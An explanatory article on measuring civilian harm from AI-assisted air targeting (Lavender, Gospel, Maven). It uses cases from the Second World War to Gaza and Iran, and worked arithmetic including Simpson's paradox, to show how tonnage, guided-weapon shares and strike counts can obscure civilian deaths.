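# Measuring who is harmed by AI-assisted targeting: what headline figures show and hide

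## Air strikes, AI targeting systems and the figures reported about them

An air strike is an attack by a crewed or uncrewed aircraft on people or objects on the ground. A campaign can include many thousands of strikes, and outsiders learn about it mostly through a few headline figures, which are single totals, averages or percentages that stand for the whole campaign. Examples are the tons of bombs dropped, the number of targets struck, the share of weapons that were guided, the accuracy rate and the death toll. Over the past decade, the United States and Israel have begun using artificial intelligence to help find and choose targets. People argue fiercely about whether this has made civilians safer or less safe, and both sides rely largely on headline figures.

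Those figures come from different stages of a strike and count different things. Nearly all the claims about harm also depend on who is classified as a civilian.

### Civilians and combatants

The law of war distinguishes combatants from civilians. Combatants are the members of a warring party's armed forces, apart from medical and religious staff. An enemy may attack them at any time until they surrender, are captured, or are too wounded or sick to fight. Everyone else is a civilian, and nobody may deliberately attack civilians except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Direct participation means supporting one side through acts that are themselves likely to harm the other, such as firing a rocket, planting a mine or spotting targets for artillery. Baking bread for fighters or voting for their party does not count.

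Armed groups that are not state armies make this harder. Their fighters are not combatants in the strict treaty sense, though military statements and casualty counts commonly call them that. According to a statement by the IDF (2024), the Israeli military accepts as lawful targets people whom it identifies as members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who directly participate in hostilities. Who counts as a "member" is disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes only those whose continuing job is to fight, so a group's clerks and politicians remain civilians. A report of "militants killed" therefore depends on whom the person counting treats as a member. The law presumes that someone is a civilian in cases of doubt, and Human Rights Watch (2024) invokes this rule against software that assigns suspicion across a whole population.

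### From intelligence to damage assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the US military's targeting procedure. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the London defence institute RUSI, describes similar steps for Israel.

In a hypothetical strike, intercepted calls and drone video lead analysts to believe, with some confidence, that the commander of a rocket unit sleeps on the third floor of an apartment block. If software sifts the intelligence, that confidence may take the form of a score. The system flags people or places that score above a chosen threshold, and the number flagged is the earliest figure an outsider is likely to hear.

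An analyst then nominates the man as a target and opens a file on him. Staff add detail while he is on a list of candidates, and a board checks the nomination against the commander's aims, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders on when its troops may use force. He joins the list of targets open to attack only after that check. Hospitals, schools and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list. A further check by the wider intelligence agencies is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because it would strain the agencies' capacity. That limit matters more as nominations increase. The figure from this stage is the number of targets produced, or the size of the "target bank", which is counted before any of those targets is struck.

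Planners next choose the weapon and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the civilians they expect the strike to harm. They do the two together because the estimate depends on the bomb. The American method, as set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), has five levels. The analyst draws a line around the target at a distance that covers the weapon's effects and its likely error, then looks for homes or other protected objects inside. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the work stops. At the first three levels, "low" means a chance below 10 per cent that a person standing unprotected outside the line is seriously wounded. If there are homes inside, the analyst considers other weapons, or a fuze that lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, and redraws the line. If no adjustment clears the area, the analyst moves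 to the fifth level and uses population density tables to estimate the number of civilian casualties. For the apartment block, the estimate might be eight dead.

The method leaves out anyone whose presence the planners cannot predict, such as people walking or driving past. It also doesn't account for weapons that don't work as designed, or for secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off stored munitions or fuel.

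A commander decides whether to approve the strike. Under the 2015 rules, the decision went to a higher level if the estimate exceeded a set cutoff. Such a cutoff is a civilian allowance, the most expected civilian deaths for which a commander at a given level may approve a strike. Suppose it is ten here, so the commander can sign. The Pentagon has since told the trade publication Defense Daily that a later, classified edition of the method removed such cutoffs. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, also quoted by Defense Daily, thought this was a loss because the cutoffs had forced officers to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. The estimate is still used, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists a casualty worksheet among its materials. For Gaza, RUSI relays press reports of allowances of 15 to 20 civilians for a junior militant and over 100 for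 a senior commander. The IDF maintains that its procedures require an individual assessment for every strike. An allowance determines who may approve a strike, and staying under it does not make an attack lawful.

The aircraft drops one guided bomb at two in the morning. The attack stage produces the best-known headline figures: bombs dropped, tonnage, targets struck and the share of bombs that were guided.

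Damage assessment begins soon after a strike. In the initial report, assessors judge whether the strike hit its target, usually from a single source such as cockpit video. Later reports cover whether the target can still function and how its loss affects the enemy's wider system. US doctrine also includes civilian harm in the assessment, but video of a collapsed building is a poor guide to who was under it. Hit rates, counts of fighters killed and the military's own count of civilian dead all come from this stage.

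These steps describe a planned strike. When a target appears without warning, staff shorten the same steps, and an observer on the ground or the aircrew may make the collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase risk. According to RUSI, Israel apparently moved towards such strikes in Gaza as it used up its prepared targets.

### Three meanings of "precision"

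A bomb lands one metre from its aimpoint and kills the man in the third-floor flat, who is the rocket commander. It also kills eight neighbours, the number the planners had forecast.

Whether that strike was precise depends on what is measured. Weapon accuracy, which is how close a munition lands to the attacker's aim point, was very high. Identification accuracy, which is how often the chosen person or place is what the attacker believes it to be, was perfect, at one out of one. Civilian harm was also high. Eight of the nine people killed were civilians, although nobody had made a mistake.

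Public statements often blur these meanings. A guided bomb is called a "precision weapon" because of where it lands, but the term also makes the effects of the blast sound precise. Sylvia writes in the RUSI commentary that "precision does not equate to discrimination". A 2,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit is precise, yet it has a lethal radius of hundreds of metres. Similarly, the error rate that press reports attach to Lavender, an Israeli system, concerns the identification of targets and does not measure harm to people nearby.

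Engineers can measure weapon accuracy well. The American method, set out in a 2015 Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, expresses delivery error as the radius of a circle within which 90 per cent of munitions should land. It combines this with the error in the target's coordinates by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 3 metres and 4 metres give a total error of 5 metres. This calculation does not account for who is in the building. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs note that operational feedback indicated that most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentified targets. Better guidance does not prevent misidentification, but better intelligence might, which is a point in favour of software that improves identification. However, an "incident" in a military's records is presumably harm that went beyond the plan, so harm to the eight neighbours might not be recorded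 as one, because it was forecast and approved.

### What decision support systems do

A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or actions to the people who make the decisions. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s. Early versions relied on intricate hand-built decision trees, while current ones learn patterns from large datasets. Some only process intelligence, for instance by recognising vehicles in images or translating and summarising intercepted calls. Others also nominate targets, and Wood and colleagues consider these more dangerous because they let people hand over the judgement about who might live or die. Later in the process, software can also help forecast civilian harm. In Gaza, it has done so by combining drone footage with mobile phone signals to count the people in an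 area, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald.

The systems that come up most often are these:

- **Lavender** (Israel) rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.
- **The Gospel**, or Habsora in Hebrew (Israel), suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible targets.
- **Maven Smart System** (United States), which the company Palantir supplies, fuses data from many sources, identifies priority targets and helps to choose weapons.

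The Israeli military disputes part of this, saying that Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence and that inclusion in it is never enough by itself to make someone a target. Maven's role is less contested. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials described its use against Iran. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US regional command had Maven by March 2026.

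### The dispute over civilian harm

Defenders of these tools argue that better information means fewer mistakes. The IDF says the tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error, that an analyst must independently examine each suggestion, and that a commander always decides whether to strike. In a statement to the Washington Post, it said, "If anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage". *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) weighs the critics' account against a defence by the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the tools only "a very preliminary" part of targeting, with more checks to follow. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties.

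This argument is reasonable but incomplete. An analyst who can check a suspect against many sources should make fewer errors than one who can check only two. Sylvia, a harsh critic of Israel's conduct, accepts that machine learning could in principle reduce errors in this way.

The critics' main reply is that the tools multiply strikes and widen the set of people attacked, so accuracy is the wrong thing to focus on. The most quoted evidence comes from Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, who said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. At that rate it would produce 36,500 a year, or 730 times as many, though this counts targets generated rather than struck. For the United States, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000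 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before Maven. An army with that many targets can attack people it would once have left alone, and some of the people who spoke to the Post argued that automation had led to low-level militants being targeted in this way.

Speed can also weaken the checks that the militaries' case relies on. Two people familiar with Lavender told the Post that early in the Gaza war, the number of human sources needed to confirm one of its predictions fell from two to one, and a soldier described attacks with no corroboration. The IDF rules forbid this, so the disagreement is about whether the rules were followed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics of American targeting raised a similar worry at a Washington hearing in September 2026. In *Maven's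 dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia reduced harm.

Civilian deaths per strike can fall while total civilian deaths rise, so an air force and its critics can both be right. Suppose that an air force makes 100 strikes a month and kills an average of two civilians per strike, or 200 a month. It adopts a new system, and the average falls to one but the number of strikes rises to 500, so 500 civilians now die each month. The air force can truthfully say that it has halved the harm per strike, and its critics can truthfully say that two and a half times as many civilians are dying. Measuring either number more carefully would not resolve the disagreement, because one is an average for a single strike and the other is a total for the campaign. Even a correct accuracy rate is therefore not enough to support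 a claim that AI spares civilians without the number of strikes.

It also needs the target mix, meaning the share of strikes aimed at each type of target (homes, depots, vehicles and individuals). If most of the 400 additional strikes hit family homes at night, more of the dead will be children, but neither the average nor the total will show this.

A death toll also cannot show what would have happened without the software. Misztal's argument could hold even if deaths rose, provided the war would otherwise have lasted longer, and the critics could still be right if deaths fell only because there was less fighting. Outsiders usually cannot tell which strikes involved the software. Human Rights Watch, for example, could not document when and where Israel was using its tools. A count of targets has a different limitation, because it gives every target the same weight. On the day that produced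 the figure of 1,000 in Iran, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed over 170 people, most of them pupils, by Klare's account.

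## What tonnage, target counts and guided-weapon shares measure

Military staffs collect most of these figures to track their own work. The US General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, treated them as measures of effort in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), its evaluation of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. The report classes tonnage and the numbers of targets, strikes and bombs as "weight of effort", and the split between guided and unguided bombs as "type of effort". The auditors took results from a separate set of damage reports. Readers can learn something about civilian harm from measures of effort only if they also know roughly where the bombs fell and who was there.

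### Tonnage

Tonnage is the total weight of the bombs dropped. The GAO calculated it from strike records by adding up the bombs' weights in pounds and dividing by 2,000 to get US tons. These weights include the steel casing, which usually makes up more than half of an ordinary bomb's weight, so tonnage is only a rough guide to explosive force. Bomb tonnage also leaves out artillery, and the GAO's bomb totals excluded ammunition from aircraft guns.

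In the Second World War, tonnage often had to stand in for damage, which nobody could see. British crews who bombed Germany at night gave encouraging reports of their own results. By 1941 the Royal Air Force was fitting cameras that took a picture when the bombs left the aircraft. David Bensusan Butt, a civil servant working for an aide to Churchill, compared 633 of these photographs with the crews' claims. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports his finding that, in June and July 1941, one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Over the industrial Ruhr, only one in ten had. A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles, so a crew could bomb the wrong town and still be counted as within five miles of the target. Butt's figures also left out the many aircraft that never attacked.

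A later estimate put 49 per cent of the bombs Britain dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 in open country, where they presumably killed few people. The air force responded to the Butt Report partly by improving navigation and partly by targeting whole cities, which its crews could find. A ton of bombs was then much more likely to land on somebody's home, but tonnage figures would not have reflected this.

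The 1991 Gulf War is a similar example. By the GAO's calculation, the United States dropped 85 per cent as much tonnage a day as it had averaged over Germany and Japan in the Second World War, but this does not imply that Iraqi civilians died at 85 per cent of the earlier rate.

Bomb size weakens the link further. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight. A 250-pound bomb holds about an eighth of the explosive in a 2,000-pound bomb, so its blast reaches half as far and covers a quarter of the area. Eight of the small bombs weigh one ton, the same as a single large one, but if they fall well apart they cover twice the area and can hit eight buildings instead of one. (The rule describes blast in the open. Walls, fragments and collapsing floors complicate it.)

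Suppose an air force drops 100 one-ton bombs in a month, and each kills eight civilians on average, for a total of 800 deaths. The next month it drops 400 bombs that weigh an eighth of a ton each and kill three civilians on average. Tonnage falls by half, from 100 to 50, but deaths rise to 1,200. A spokesman who cited the fall in tonnage as a sign of restraint would mislead people, even though the figure is correct.

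A small tonnage can also do great harm. Airwars' *Death in the city*, a study of recent battles for cities in Iraq and Syria, describes an American attack on two or more rooftop snipers in western Mosul in March 2017. According to the US investigation, the attackers chose a 500-pound bomb (a quarter of a ton) with a delayed fuze to limit damage. At least 105 civilians died.

If an air force keeps dropping similar bombs on similar places, a doubling of tonnage is a good reason to expect more destruction, and the figure is often available long before anyone has counted the dead. But tonnage is a poor basis for comparing two wars, or two periods in which an air force used different bombs.

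### The share of guided weapons

A guided weapon steers itself towards a laser spot, a set of coordinates or an image. The guided-weapon share is the number of guided weapons used divided by the total number of weapons used. According to the research organisation RAND, coalition aircraft used 2,025 weapons over five months at Kobani, a Syrian town that Islamic State besieged. Of these, 1,700 were precision-guided, a share of 84 per cent.

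The guided share of munitions depends heavily on how it is calculated. For the 1991 war, the GAO reports that 8 per cent of munitions were guided, but it also gives a ratio of one guided munition to nineteen unguided, which is 5 per cent. Aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones on each successfully destroyed target, so the guided share by weight was 20 per cent for those targets. The guided share by cost was about 84 per cent.

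All of these percentages describe equipment and don't measure whether the weapons hit anything. The GAO found that the Pentagon and its suppliers had often overstated their accuracy. Texas Instruments advertised its most advanced laser-guidance system with the phrase "one target, one bomb", which Pentagon officials adopted. In a sample of 20 targets, the GAO found none that had received only one such bomb. The average was four and the maximum was ten. Four explosions are more dangerous than one for people living nearby, even if each bomb lands where its crew intended.

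The F-117 stealth aircraft, which dropped laser-guided bombs, had a reported hit rate of 80 per cent, but the GAO put the chance that a planned F-117 strike hit its target at between 41 and 60 per cent. The GAO's figure was lower partly because a scheduled mission had only a 75 per cent probability of releasing its bomb, and partly because about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records. Only the bombs released could harm civilians. Dividing the GAO's range by 0.75 gives a hit rate of about 55 to 80 per cent for those bombs, so 20 to 45 per cent of them may have landed elsewhere and would still count towards the guided-weapon share.

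Pilots also risked misidentifying targets. In 1991 they mostly flew above the reach of Iraqi guns, which made it harder to tell what they were attacking. Cloud, smoke and dust added to the difficulty.

Supporters of guided weapons thought the auditors had been unfair. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud*, a reply to an unclassified summary from 1996, complained that the GAO had given the impression that precision weapons performed no better than older and cheaper ones. They have a point, because the GAO accepted that small targets needed clearly fewer laser-guided bombs than unguided ones, and a Center for Naval Analyses study of a few Iraqi bridges found the same. When an air force destroys a bridge in a town, the residents are better off if it needs four bombs rather than forty. The GAO's evaluation is good evidence against inflated claims of accuracy, but it examined military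 effectiveness and cost and did not measure civilian deaths.

#### Raqqa

The battle for Raqqa, Islamic State's capital in Syria, is a harder case for anyone relying on the guided-weapon share. An American-led coalition bombed and shelled the city from June to October 2017 while a Kurdish-led militia, the Syrian Democratic Forces, fought through its streets. Airwars estimates that about 95 per cent of the munitions the coalition dropped from the air in the war against Islamic State were guided. The coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, challenged anyone to find "a more precise air campaign in the history of warfare".

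By the end, the fighting in Raqqa had damaged or destroyed an estimated 11,000 buildings. CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians* reports that 60 to 80 per cent of the city was uninhabitable. The Pentagon has acknowledged 178 civilian deaths, while PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) puts the likely toll from coalition attacks at 1,600 or more.

The Pentagon commissioned RAND to find out what had happened. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots, aid workers and journalists, and reviewed strike logs, after-action reports and casualty assessments. Irving's *Civilian Casualties* (2022), RAND's summary, says the researchers found a strong emphasis on protecting civilians throughout the chain of command. The causes they identified had little to do with weapon accuracy.

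Most strikes were unplanned. Militia fighters pinned down by a sniper would call for help, and American planners often had only minutes to look for civilians nearby. The planners depended on aerial surveillance, which could not detect families in a basement. The militia was losing fighters and often preferred bringing down a whole building to searching it for one sniper. The coalition had also surrounded the city, which pushed Islamic State's fighters further in and made it more dangerous for residents to leave.

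A more accurate bomb would not have prevented the deaths from one coalition airstrike, which destroyed a five-storey residential building with families sheltering in its basement. The strike killed at least 32 people, 20 of them children, according to an investigation by Amnesty International and Airwars that *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) describes.

The 95 per cent figure also covers only weapons dropped from the air. A senior adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that US Marines near Raqqa fired 30,000 artillery rounds in five months, and Airwars judged from photographs and other evidence that most of the rounds fired into the city were unguided. To take an invented number for the air campaign, suppose that aircraft dropped 10,000 munitions on the city, 95 per cent of them guided, and that all 30,000 artillery rounds were unguided. The guided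 share of everything fired would then be 9,500 out of 40,000, or about 24 per cent.

Airwars also compares the coalition with Russia. It thinks perhaps 5 per cent of Russia's munitions in Syria were guided. It attributes between about 6,250 and 9,600 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria up to March 2018 to the coalition, and cites local monitors who blame Russia for at least 7,000 in Syria. The comparison is suggestive, but it is not a fair test of guided weapons because the two campaigns differed in length and in the amount of ordnance used. They also differed in intent, since investigators have extensively documented Russian attacks on hospitals. The comparison does show that a high guided share does not guarantee a low death toll.

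### Strikes, targets and munitions

Counts of strikes and targets measure tempo, or how much a force attacks in a given time. Official statements switch between several units when reporting these counts, although they sound more concrete than tonnage.

Suppose two jets attack a compound of three buildings and drop six bombs in total. One officer may log this as one strike and another as two, one for each aircraft. The compound may count as one target or three, and the munition count is six. All of these figures are accurate, and a press release can use any of them.

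In the database that the GAO used, a numbered "target" could be an entire airfield with many aircraft shelters, so the auditors treated their total of 862 targets as a minimum. They also counted some "strikes" in which bad weather had stopped the attack, because getting an aircraft to the area takes fuel, planning and escorts whether or not it drops anything. Including these makes sense in a study of effort but would be misleading in a calculation of how often strikes harm civilians.

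In Mosul, by contrast, one strike often included many separate attacks. The coalition declared more than 1,250 airstrikes there between October 2016 and June 2017, aimed at thousands of targets, and its officials told Airwars that its air and artillery units had fired more than 29,000 munitions. That is about 23 munitions for each declared airstrike, although including artillery inflates the ratio. Allies also reported in different units. For Raqqa, Britain announced 215 targets struck and France announced 50 airstrikes, so the two figures cannot sensibly be added.

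A civilian harm rate is the share of strikes that kill or injure at least one civilian. Readers need to know the denominator, because the choice of unit can change the rate by a factor of more than twenty. If 50 attacks in Mosul had harmed civilians, the rate would have been 4 per cent of the declared airstrikes, but less than 0.2 per cent if divided by the number of munitions.

#### Gaza

By 10 November 2023, after 35 days of war, the Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) takes this figure from an earlier investigation by the same magazine, +972, which is strongly critical of the war. The article adds that the figure is more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014.

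That comparison understates the change in pace. Fifteen thousand targets in 35 days is about 430 a day. Less than half as many in 51 days is fewer than 150 a day, so the daily rate over the 35 days was at least 2.9 times as high. This assumes that the army defined a target the same way in both wars.

Ben Daniel argues that AI made this scale possible by producing new targets when the existing list ran short. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

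If both totals use the same unit, the army struck about 750 targets a day at the start and about 410 a day over the next 33 days. The faster start presumably drew on targets that analysts had prepared before the war. Software may well explain how the army kept striking targets afterwards, but the count cannot confirm this because it does not record how each target was found. Part of the total may instead come from the shift to unplanned strikes that RUSI describes. The exchange also shows that leaders can start to treat a high target count as an aim in itself.

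#### Iran

The two best-known American figures for the 2026 war in Iran are in different units. CSIS gives more than 1,000 *targets* in the first 24 hours. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) gives 13,500 *strikes* and says that Maven supported almost all of them, citing a Reuters report of 20 March 2026 rather than a statement by the military. A total as of 20 March would cover only the first three weeks of the war, which began on 28 February. Without the original statement, it is unclear which period the number covers and what the military counted as a strike. Dividing 13,500 by 1,000 therefore would not show how long the opening pace lasted.

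Critics, like generals, can misuse these counts, for example by using them to infer how long people spent checking each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but planners may have checked many of the first day's targets weeks earlier, and many teams can work at once. With 100 teams working around the clock, each would have had nearly two and a half hours per target. The real time could be much shorter or much longer. To find out, an investigator needs staffing records and the times at which people opened and approved each file.

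#### What the counts are good for

Counts of strikes and munitions are still useful, and the best evidence for this comes from Mosul. Airwars obtained the coalition's monthly munition totals for March to July 2017 and compared them with the civilian deaths that local sources blamed on the coalition. In March the coalition fired 5,500 munitions and local sources alleged 1,308 deaths, or about 24 per 100 munitions. In April both numbers fell by roughly two-fifths, to 3,400 and 743. The ratio stayed at 21 or 22 from April to June, even though the coalition fired a fifth more munitions in June than in May. From March to June, an analyst could have estimated the number of alleged deaths fairly well from the munition count alone.

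The guess would have failed in July, when munitions fell by 73 per cent, to 1,113, but alleged deaths fell by only 9 per cent, to 796, or about 72 for every 100 munitions. The fighting had closed in on the last few streets of the Old City, and Airwars thinks that its ferocity, along with confusion over which army was firing, may partly explain the gap. The data cover only five months, and the deaths are allegations. Iraqi forces were also firing heavily and may have caused some of the deaths blamed on the coalition. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if munition counts track harm while the surroundings stay much the same.

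These figures are also available sooner than a list of the dead, which can take years to compile. An army can announce its strikes within hours, and it often wants to, because a large number suggests progress.

The figures may not be hard to hide. Airwars found that inconsistent statements by American officials had obscured the number of weapons fired at Raqqa, and could say only that it was at least 21,000 and possibly thousands more. Destruction on that scale is much harder to conceal. UN analysts used satellite images to find that about 193,000 buildings in Gaza, 78 per cent of the total, had been damaged or destroyed by July 2025. That count covers every cause of damage, including ground fighting, so it cannot be used to verify a count of air strikes, but it would discredit an army's claim to have done little bombing.

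| Figure | Unit | Valid use | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnage | Weight of bombs, including the casing | Following the scale of bombing while bomb sizes and locations stay similar | Presenting a fall in tonnage as a fall in deaths |
| Guided-weapon share | Guided munitions as a percentage of all munitions, by number, weight or cost | Describing a force's equipment and how it uses its stocks | Treating it as the share of attacks that spared civilians, or leaving out artillery |
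| Munitions fired | Single bombs, missiles or shells | Early warning that harm in a city is probably rising | Assuming that deaths per munition stay constant when the fighting moves |
| Strikes | One attack, which may involve no munitions or dozens | Following the tempo of one force that keeps the same definition | Adding up allies' totals, or changing the unit to lower a harm rate |
| Targets struck | One entry on a target list, from a vehicle to an airfield | Judging the demand on the people who find and check targets | Working out the time spent checking each target, or crediting the total to software |

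## Breaking a civilian death toll into its parts

Tonnage and strike counts measure what an air force does. To work out how many civilians it kills, a reader also needs to know how often its strikes harm civilians and how many die when they do:

*civilian deaths = strikes × civilian harm rate × civilians killed per harmful strike*

A harmful strike is one that kills or injures at least one civilian. Suppose an air force makes 1,000 strikes and 5 per cent of them harm civilians. That is 50 harmful strikes. If they kill an average of four civilians each, 200 civilians die.

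The formula is true by definition. It predicts nothing, and it holds for any campaign, including the American one in Somalia, as long as all the figures use the same definition of a strike and cover the same dates. It is useful because different decisions affect different factors. Waiting for a family to leave before bombing a house lowers the harm rate. A smaller bomb may leave the harm rate unchanged but kill two neighbours instead of six. Finding more targets raises the number of strikes. If an official announces that a new system has reduced civilian harm, readers can ask which factor fell and what happened to the other two.

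### Depots and homes

A single average is a poor summary when the targets are very different. A bomb on an ammunition depot outside town will often kill no civilians, whereas a bomb on a house at night is likely to hit a sleeping family. It is better to do the sum for each kind of target separately and then add the results:

*civilian deaths = (depot strikes × civilian deaths per depot strike) + (home strikes × civilian deaths per home strike) + the same for every other kind of target*

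Civilian deaths per strike equals the harm rate multiplied by the civilians killed per harmful strike, so this is the same identity with its last two factors combined.

In this invented example, an air force attacks only depots and homes. The table compares periods of equal length before and after the air force adopts an AI targeting tool.

| | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Civilian deaths |
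|---|---|---|---|
| Before: depots | 900 | 0.2 | 180 |
| Before: homes | 100 | 4.0 | 400 |
| **Before: all** | **1,000** | **0.58** | **580** |
| After: depots | 900 | 0.1 | 90 |
| After: homes | 600 | 3.0 | 1,800 |
| **After: all** | **1,500** | **1.26** | **1,890** |

Civilian deaths per strike fell by half for depots and by a quarter for homes. Yet total civilian deaths more than tripled, and the average strike killed more than twice as many civilians as before.

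The overall average rose because homes went from 10 per cent of all strikes to 40 per cent. The average weights each kind of target by its share of strikes, so it was 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 0.58 civilian deaths per strike before the tool and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.26 afterwards. Even with the tool, a home strike killed on average 15 times as many civilians as a depot strike had without it, so the shift towards homes outweighed the fall in deaths per strike for each kind of target.

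Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A trend that holds within every group can reverse in the combined data if the groups' relative sizes change. The paradox here concerns the average number of civilian deaths per strike. The total also rose because the air force made 50% more strikes. If it had made only 1,000 strikes with the new target mix, 1,260 civilians would have died, still more than double the original toll. If it had kept the old mix, the average would have fallen to 0.39 deaths per strike.

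Suppose the tool also let the air force use smaller bombs, and the load per strike fell from 1 tonne to 0.25 tonnes. Total tonnage then fell from 1,000 to 375. A press officer could truthfully announce that the air force had cut the explosive weight it dropped by over 60 per cent and had made strikes on every kind of target safer.

The average number of civilians killed per harmful strike could fall even as harmful strikes became more common. If 5 per cent of depot strikes and 80 per cent of home strikes harmed civilians before the tool was introduced, and 4 and 75 per cent did so afterwards, harmful strikes would rise from 125 to 486 and the overall harm rate from 12.5 to 32.4 per cent. But civilian deaths per harmful strike would fall from 4.6 to 3.9. An air force that published only that average would seem to be reducing civilian harm.

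The air force in this example didn't intend to kill any of these civilians, but anyone who knew the rates could have forecast roughly 1,800 deaths in homes before the first strike. Crawford (2013), in *Accountability for Killing*, examines deaths like these in America's wars since 2001. They were foreseeable, but people too often dismiss them as accidents.

The result also depends on how targets are classified. If an air force records a house where a militant sleeps as a "command post", homes account for fewer of the recorded strikes, and strikes on military sites look more dangerous to civilians. Finer categories might change the result again, for instance if the later strikes on homes hit larger buildings. Before seeing the results, an evaluator should pick categories that predict whether civilians will be present, such as building use, time of day and neighbourhood density.

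Israel's air campaigns in Syria and Gaza illustrate how much the type and location of targets can affect civilian deaths. The Intercept's *Israel Killed Up to 192 Palestinian Civilians in May 2021 Attacks* reports Airwars' estimate that hundreds of Israeli strikes in Syria over eight years killed between 14 and 40 civilians. In Gaza, Israeli attacks killed up to 192 in 11 days. The strikes in Syria were aimed at air bases, troop convoys and weapons stores, mostly away from built-up areas, while Gaza is one of the most crowded places in the world. The IDF told Airwars that armed groups in Gaza deliberately place their military assets among civilians. An average across both campaigns would depend heavily on the share of strikes in Gaza. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of target type, because the pace of the fighting and the surroundings also differed.

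### Other changes that headline figures miss

Even if the target mix stays the same, total deaths can rise while deaths per strike fall, as happened with the air force that halved the deaths per strike but made five times as many strikes. When deaths per strike fall by half, the total rises if the number of strikes more than doubles, and when they fall by a quarter, it rises if strikes increase by more than a third.

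The victims can also change while the total stays the same. Suppose an air force makes 500 strikes on vehicles in a year and kills 0.4 civilians per strike, or 200 in all. Most of the dead are adult men, and one in twenty is a child, so ten children die. The next year, better surveillance lowers the rate for vehicle strikes to 0.25. The air force makes 480 vehicle strikes, which kill 120 civilians, and 20 strikes on homes, which kill four civilians each, or 80. The number of strikes, the death toll and the average are unchanged. But if one in twenty of those killed in vehicle strikes is still a child, and half of those killed in homes are children, the number of children killed rises from ten to 46. Detecting this change requires a record of who died and where.

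Who bears the harm depends partly on how a state chooses to fight. Dill (2015), in *The 21st-Century Belligerent's Trilemma*, describes three "logics" of waging war: sufficiency, efficiency and moral liability. Roughly, an army following sufficiency attacks only what it must to defeat the enemy's forces. Under efficiency it attacks whatever will achieve its political aims fastest, and under moral liability it attacks the individuals it holds responsible for the threat. In Dill's view, international law requires sufficiency. Software that tracks named individuals makes the moral liability approach easier to attempt, but those individuals often live with their families.

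### Why a more precise tool might widen targeting

In the depots example, strikes on homes rose sixfold. The tool may not have contributed to this, because wars intensify for many reasons. But several writers argue that precision itself encourages armed forces to attack more often and in more dangerous places.

Accurate weapons may lead to more strikes because each target takes fewer aircraft and weapons to destroy. Conetta (2017), a defence analyst, estimates that destroying a target might now take an eighth as many aircraft as in the Vietnam era and 2 per cent as many weapons. An air force could use that saving to bomb much less, or to attack eight times as many targets with the same number of aircraft. Conetta concludes that air forces do "spend down" their improved safety by attacking less safe targets. He also thinks that accurate weapons make governments readier to go to war, in which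 case the extra strikes include whole campaigns. His evidence is mainly a list of deadly mistakes in places such as residential districts and crowded towns, which he believes overconfidence made possible. The list supports his suspicion, but it doesn't show which of those strikes an air force with cruder weapons would have decided against.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched over 25,000 air raids in Yemen between 2015 and 2022. More than a third hit civilian sites, including farms, markets, fishing boats and water infrastructure, according to Bales and Mutschler's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*. Monitors could not identify the target in another 39 per cent. Bales and Mutschler argue that the two states would have thought it wasteful to carpet-bomb most of these sites with unguided weapons, and that precision made attacking them cost-efficient.

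Targeting software saves both bombs and analysts' time. Whether the time saved leads to more strikes depends on what was limiting the air force. If it had idle aircraft and too few approved targets, as General Halevi's answer to Netanyahu suggests was the case in Gaza, faster nominations can raise the number of strikes. If it was short of bombs or crews, faster nominations would mainly change which targets it attacks.

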